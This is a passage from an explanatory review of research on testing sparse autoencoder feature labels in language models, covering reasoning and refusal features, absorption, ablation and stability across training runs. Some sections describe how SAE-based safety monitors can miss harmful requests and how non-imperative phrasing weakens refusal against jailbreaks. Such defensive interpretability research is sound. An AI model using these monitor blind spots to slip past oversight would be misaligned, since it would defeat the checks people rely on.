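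Worked solutions contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" more often than web text does, so a feature for these words would also make the list. To check for this, the researchers took the words and short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web text. They measured the change in the feature's average activation $\bar a$ relative to its typical spread $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\mathrm{inserted}} - \bar a_{\mathrm{original}}}{s}.$$

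Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates had a $d$ of at least 0.2. This threshold is easy to meet, because 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and the researchers used the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, 23% to 66% of the candidates had a large effect, meaning a $d$ of at least 0.8.

Features that had not responded to inserted words went on to a second test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted against the label if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning of a strongly activating passage but changed the words, which counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.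 Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 features tested this way passed. Many activated on opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This is strong evidence that none of these features simply detects reasoning. But a language model with ten attempts may find exceptions to almost any description, so the test should also include a feature that is expected to pass, such as one for a well-defined topic. Ma and colleagues add that many features together might represent reasoning even if no single one does.

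They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top features and described the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. Guessing would give 25%, so the feature that lowered accuracy to 14% probably disrupted the model's ability to answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the features contribute to reasoning.

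### Why an SAE might prefer telltale words

The study also suggests why SAEs might learn features for stock words. As a simplified example, suppose every reasoning passage adds 3 to the activation along one direction for the word "wait". Everything else about the reasoning varies between passages and adds 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have the same squared length, since $3^2 = 9$ and $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$.

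Suppose also that the SAE penalises the sum of its feature activations, as early ones did, and has one feature for each direction. If the directions are at right angles, the best activation for a feature whose direction carries an amount $x$ is

$$f = \max(x - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the "wait" feature activates at 2.5 and the other 100 features stay at zero, so the SAE captures only the stock word. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version, and a similar result for SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active features. They offer this as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

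The argument assumes that reasoning has no single direction of its own. Refusal seems to have one or a few, so an SAE may capture refusal more easily than reasoning. Harmful intent may be more like reasoning, because harmful requests vary widely in subject but often contain the same alarming words.

### The same test for a "harmful request" feature

In this invented example, researchers compare harmful requests with ordinary ones and find two features that both seem to fit the label "harmful request". Each feature has a maximum activation of 10 on the original harmful requests.

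| Invented data | Harmful? | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for help burgling a house | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| A soup recipe with "burgle" and "weapon" inserted | No | 7 | 1 |
| A question about what "burglary" means in law | No | 6 | 2 |
| A request for help getting into a neighbour's home unseen | Yes | 0.3 | 8 |

Under the thresholds from the reasoning study, a text counts against the label if it is harmless and the feature's activation exceeds 5, or if it is harmful and the activation stays below 0.5. Feature X fails on the last three rows and seems to detect burglary vocabulary. Feature Y passes on every row, though another round of counterexamples might show that its label is wrong.

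Researchers would need many such prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including definitions, fiction, historical discussion and political metaphors. These prompts are meant to train models not to refuse because of surface cues alone, but they could also test a feature's label. A classifier removes any generated prompts that are actually harmful, and a label test would need the same check.

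If feature X failed the test, that would show its label is wrong, but X could still play a role in refusal. A feature like X might, for example, cause a model to refuse to define "burglary". To test the label "about to refuse", researchers should sort the prompts by whether the model refuses them. X might then do better than Y.

Labels can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists features chosen for a safety defence in Llama 3.1 8B. One label is about freedom of speech, but others are about music artists, healthy drinks and Java classes. Either the labels are wrong or the selection method chose features unrelated to harm, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

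### Features that match a concept but stay silent

In July 2026, Bal audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts that involved the concept and eight that did not. Bal used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction, then looked for the closest decoder direction at one layer of the model.

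Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Ablating one of the seven matching features (14%) had no effect, because that feature never fired on the concept's prompts. With so few cases, the true rate of matching features with no effect could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

Bal's toy model suggests how this can happen. Sometimes two concepts lie at opposite ends of the same line, and the SAE learns one feature for both. If the feature's direction points towards the first concept, text about the second gives the feature a negative value, which the encoder sets to zero. A monitor that reads the feature would therefore miss the second concept. Ablating the feature also does nothing to that concept, but steering the feature to a negative value produces it.

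In the better of two SAEs trained on the toy model, 2 of 22 matching features were silent for this reason. The paper's abstract reports up to 77% for a deliberately poor SAE, but that figure includes all 22 best matches, most of which were too weak to meet the paper's standard. In a rerun, 18 of that SAE's matches met the standard, and 3 of those were silent.

Matching concepts to features by direction caused another problem in GPT-2 small. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so labelling features this way would have given it eight labels.

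The 14% figure comes from GPT-2 small, which is not a chat model, so it can't be applied to refusal features. Yeo and colleagues chose refusal features partly by their similarity to the refusal direction, but they also used attribution, which gave them some protection against silent matches.

### Single-word features at different depths

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied a much simpler kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. If the label is right, ablating the feature should make the model less likely to write that word. They tested this at 208 layers, across seven combinations of language model and SAE family. At 178 of them, ablating the feature lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating random features of similar activity did.

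The effect was usually small. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed their word's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers. "Necessary" here means that a feature contributes to the word's score. The model can often still produce the word without it.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating one in the first quarter, depending on the SAE, but early ablations disrupted the layers that followed several times more. A researcher who measured only the output might therefore dismiss an early harm feature that mainly affects later refusal features.

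The results also differed between SAE families. With LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the word's rank among possible next words stayed within twice its original value after ablation 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 62 to 71% for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2. Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the same layer as the ablation, so backup features in later layers cannot explain the difference. The rest of the activation at that layer apparently already favoured the word.

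Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how each SAE family was trained. Their abstract refers to a comparison on the same base model, but they used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other families only on Gemma models and GPT-2. The difference could therefore come from the language model. Google's SAEs also gave a figure of 91% on Gemma 3 1B, much closer to LlamaScope's. The safer conclusion is that researchers should repeat ablation tests when they change either the model or the SAE.

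### Why activity does not determine effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason why a feature's activity need not predict its effect on the output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is zero on every natural prompt. Consider two possible rules for the model's output:

$$F = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G = x_1 - 5x_2.$$

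The rules $F$ and $G$ give the same output on every natural prompt, but steering by one unit along the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises $F$ by 0.6 and lowers $G$ by 3.4. Any statistic based only on natural activations and outputs is the same whichever rule the model follows, so it can't predict even whether steering will raise or lower the output, though a gradient can.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a single feature changed the answer's probability, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below chance, probably in part because it reads only the final token and so predicts no change when a feature fires earlier in the prompt.

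In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but it is consistent with the wider comparison. Their tasks did not include refusal, although the mathematical argument applies to any behaviour. The argument also helps explain why selecting features by their effect on output improved steering on AxBench.

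### Testing in five stages

In May 2026, Munigety proposed a procedure that puts several of these checks in order:

1. Before collecting data, decide what would show that a feature detects a concept and what would show that the model uses it.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on the candidates to test their effect.
4. Repeat the tests on reworded and unfamiliar text.
5. Measure how well the features work as monitors, including the cost of errors.

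In GPT-2 small's name task, the fourth stage revealed limits that the third had not. Munigety tested the features on eight names that had not been used to choose them. None of the ten chosen features was the most active for any of these names. The most active feature was always one of three others, and it was the same one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

Rewording the sentences reduced the causal effect of some features far more than others. The effect of ablating the feature for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08 logits, while the effect for "Mary" fell from 0.92 to 0.74. The attention head most responsible for the task had almost the same effect as before, so the model had probably not changed its overall method.

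The features still had an AUROC of 1.00 as monitors after the rewording, so a feature can remain a good detector after losing most of its causal effect. However, the monitor test was easy because it compared prompts where a name was the right answer with prompts that did not contain the name.

Refusal features could have similar limits. The features chosen on requests about fraud and drugs might not be the ones that matter on a new subject, and a feature that still fires on a new kind of jailbreak might no longer affect the answer. The name task cannot show how often this happens in chat models, but researchers can apply the same stages to refusal.

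### A grammar feature that changes refusal

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested refusal directly in 16 chat models. In all of them, refusal of harmful requests depended partly on grammar and was less reliable for some requests not phrased as commands. In the models whose activations they examined, a simple classifier identified harmful prompts about equally well in every grammatical form, with around 70% accuracy. These models therefore seem to represent a request's harmfulness even when they fail to refuse it.

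In Gemma 2 2B, the team traced part of this effect to a feature whose label refers to imperative verbs. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful prompt in other grammatical forms that it had previously answered. Three random features, amplified with the same settings, produced refusals in only 18% of these cases on average. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66% of the harmless prompts it had previously answered, which were designed to resemble harmful ones.

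Suppressing the feature had less effect. The model stopped refusing harmful commands in 23% of cases and gave harmful answers in only 8%. The feature can make the model refuse, but most refusals of harmful commands do not depend on it.

The label may be too narrow, because the feature could represent something broader than commands, such as being given a task. The team confirmed on separate text that the feature was more active on commands than on one other type of sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model, they found instruction-related features that also affected refusal.

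A search limited to labels about harm would have missed all of these features. Klerings and colleagues also found that open training datasets contain far more commands than other kinds of request. Training on more varied grammar lowered the worst-case rate of successful attacks from 85% to 8%. This supports their explanation without relying on the feature's label.

### How splitting and absorption mislead

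Some labels mislead because of how SAEs divide concepts. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the model responds to punctuation as a whole, ablating only the comma feature will understate the importance of punctuation.

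In absorption, the general feature remains but has gaps. *HiPACE* (2026) describes the standard example, a feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on some of them. The cause is the penalty on active features. Suppose the activation for "snake" is the sum of two directions, $d_S$ for the initial letter and $d_{\mathrm{snake}}$ for the animal. An SAE could rebuild it with two features:

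$$x = 1\cdot d_S + 1\cdot d_{\mathrm{snake}} \qquad (\text{penalty } 2\lambda).$$

But if the snake feature's own direction becomes $d_S + d_{\mathrm{snake}}$, that feature can rebuild the activation alone:

$$x = 1\cdot(d_S + d_{\mathrm{snake}}) \qquad (\text{penalty } \lambda).$$

The copy is just as accurate and the penalty is half as large, so training favours leaving the S feature inactive on "snake". *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains how researchers score this absorption. If the S feature misses three of ten words that start with S and other features take its place, the score is 30%.

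Absorption could create gaps in a safety monitor. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for harmful requests and a narrower one for bomb-making. If the narrower feature absorbs the general one's direction, the general feature will not activate on bomb-making requests. A monitor that reads only the general feature will miss those requests, and ablating the general feature will leave their harm signal intact.

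Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is missing. This may also explain some of the failures in the reasoning study, since a paraphrase that silenced one feature may have activated a narrower one instead. Checking which features became active on the paraphrases would help to show whether this happened or whether the original feature detects only stock phrases.

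Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence for a feature's description. They count selected activating passages as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require counterexamples and a description that separates the feature from similar ones. By this standard, the automated scores for the Gemma 3 labels are moderate evidence at best.

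### Whether features reappear in other SAEs

A label may also describe a feature that exists in only one training run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained groups of three SAEs on Pythia-70M that differed only in their random starting values. They called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs in its group had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

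The share of stable features was 64% with 64 features active per token, 56% with 128, and about 3% with 256. All the SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, which shared about 30% of their features.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. Six simple statistics separated stable features from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The most useful was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, although the team had expected the opposite.

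Many of the safety results for chat models rely on one SAE per model, so checking whether a feature reappears across training runs could be useful before anyone builds a monitor on it. This check would not validate the label, because a feature that detects the word "bomb" could reappear in every run and be mislabelled "harmful request" each time.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few atoms from a very long list. They prove, under further conditions on the data, that an SAE too small to learn every atom will still learn real ones, starting with the most common in its training data, and that a larger SAE will also learn rarer ones.

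Their analogy is with vocabulary. If someone who usually sees trees beside pavements invented one word for the pair, they would need two words to describe a tree in a field, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient, which favours keeping them even in a small vocabulary.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions in October 2026 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features.

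- Features in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share features for concepts common in both. Pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
- General features that disappear through splitting should return once the SAE is large enough. Some did, in tests with word prefixes, places and species.

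The third result seems to conflict with the evidence in *HiPACE* that absorption gets worse as SAEs grow. The number of active features may account for some of the difference, since absorption is worse when an SAE can use only a few features at once, and Peng and colleagues' theory requires this number to suit the data. Another possible explanation is that general features return only in SAEs larger than those most studies have used.

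These results weaken the claim that SAE features are arbitrary products of training, at least in embedding models. They don't show that the features have correct labels or affect a chat model's answers. If the theory extends to chat models, it would support Kissane and colleagues' explanation that their SAE trained on web text represented the refusal direction poorly because harmful instructions are rare in such text.
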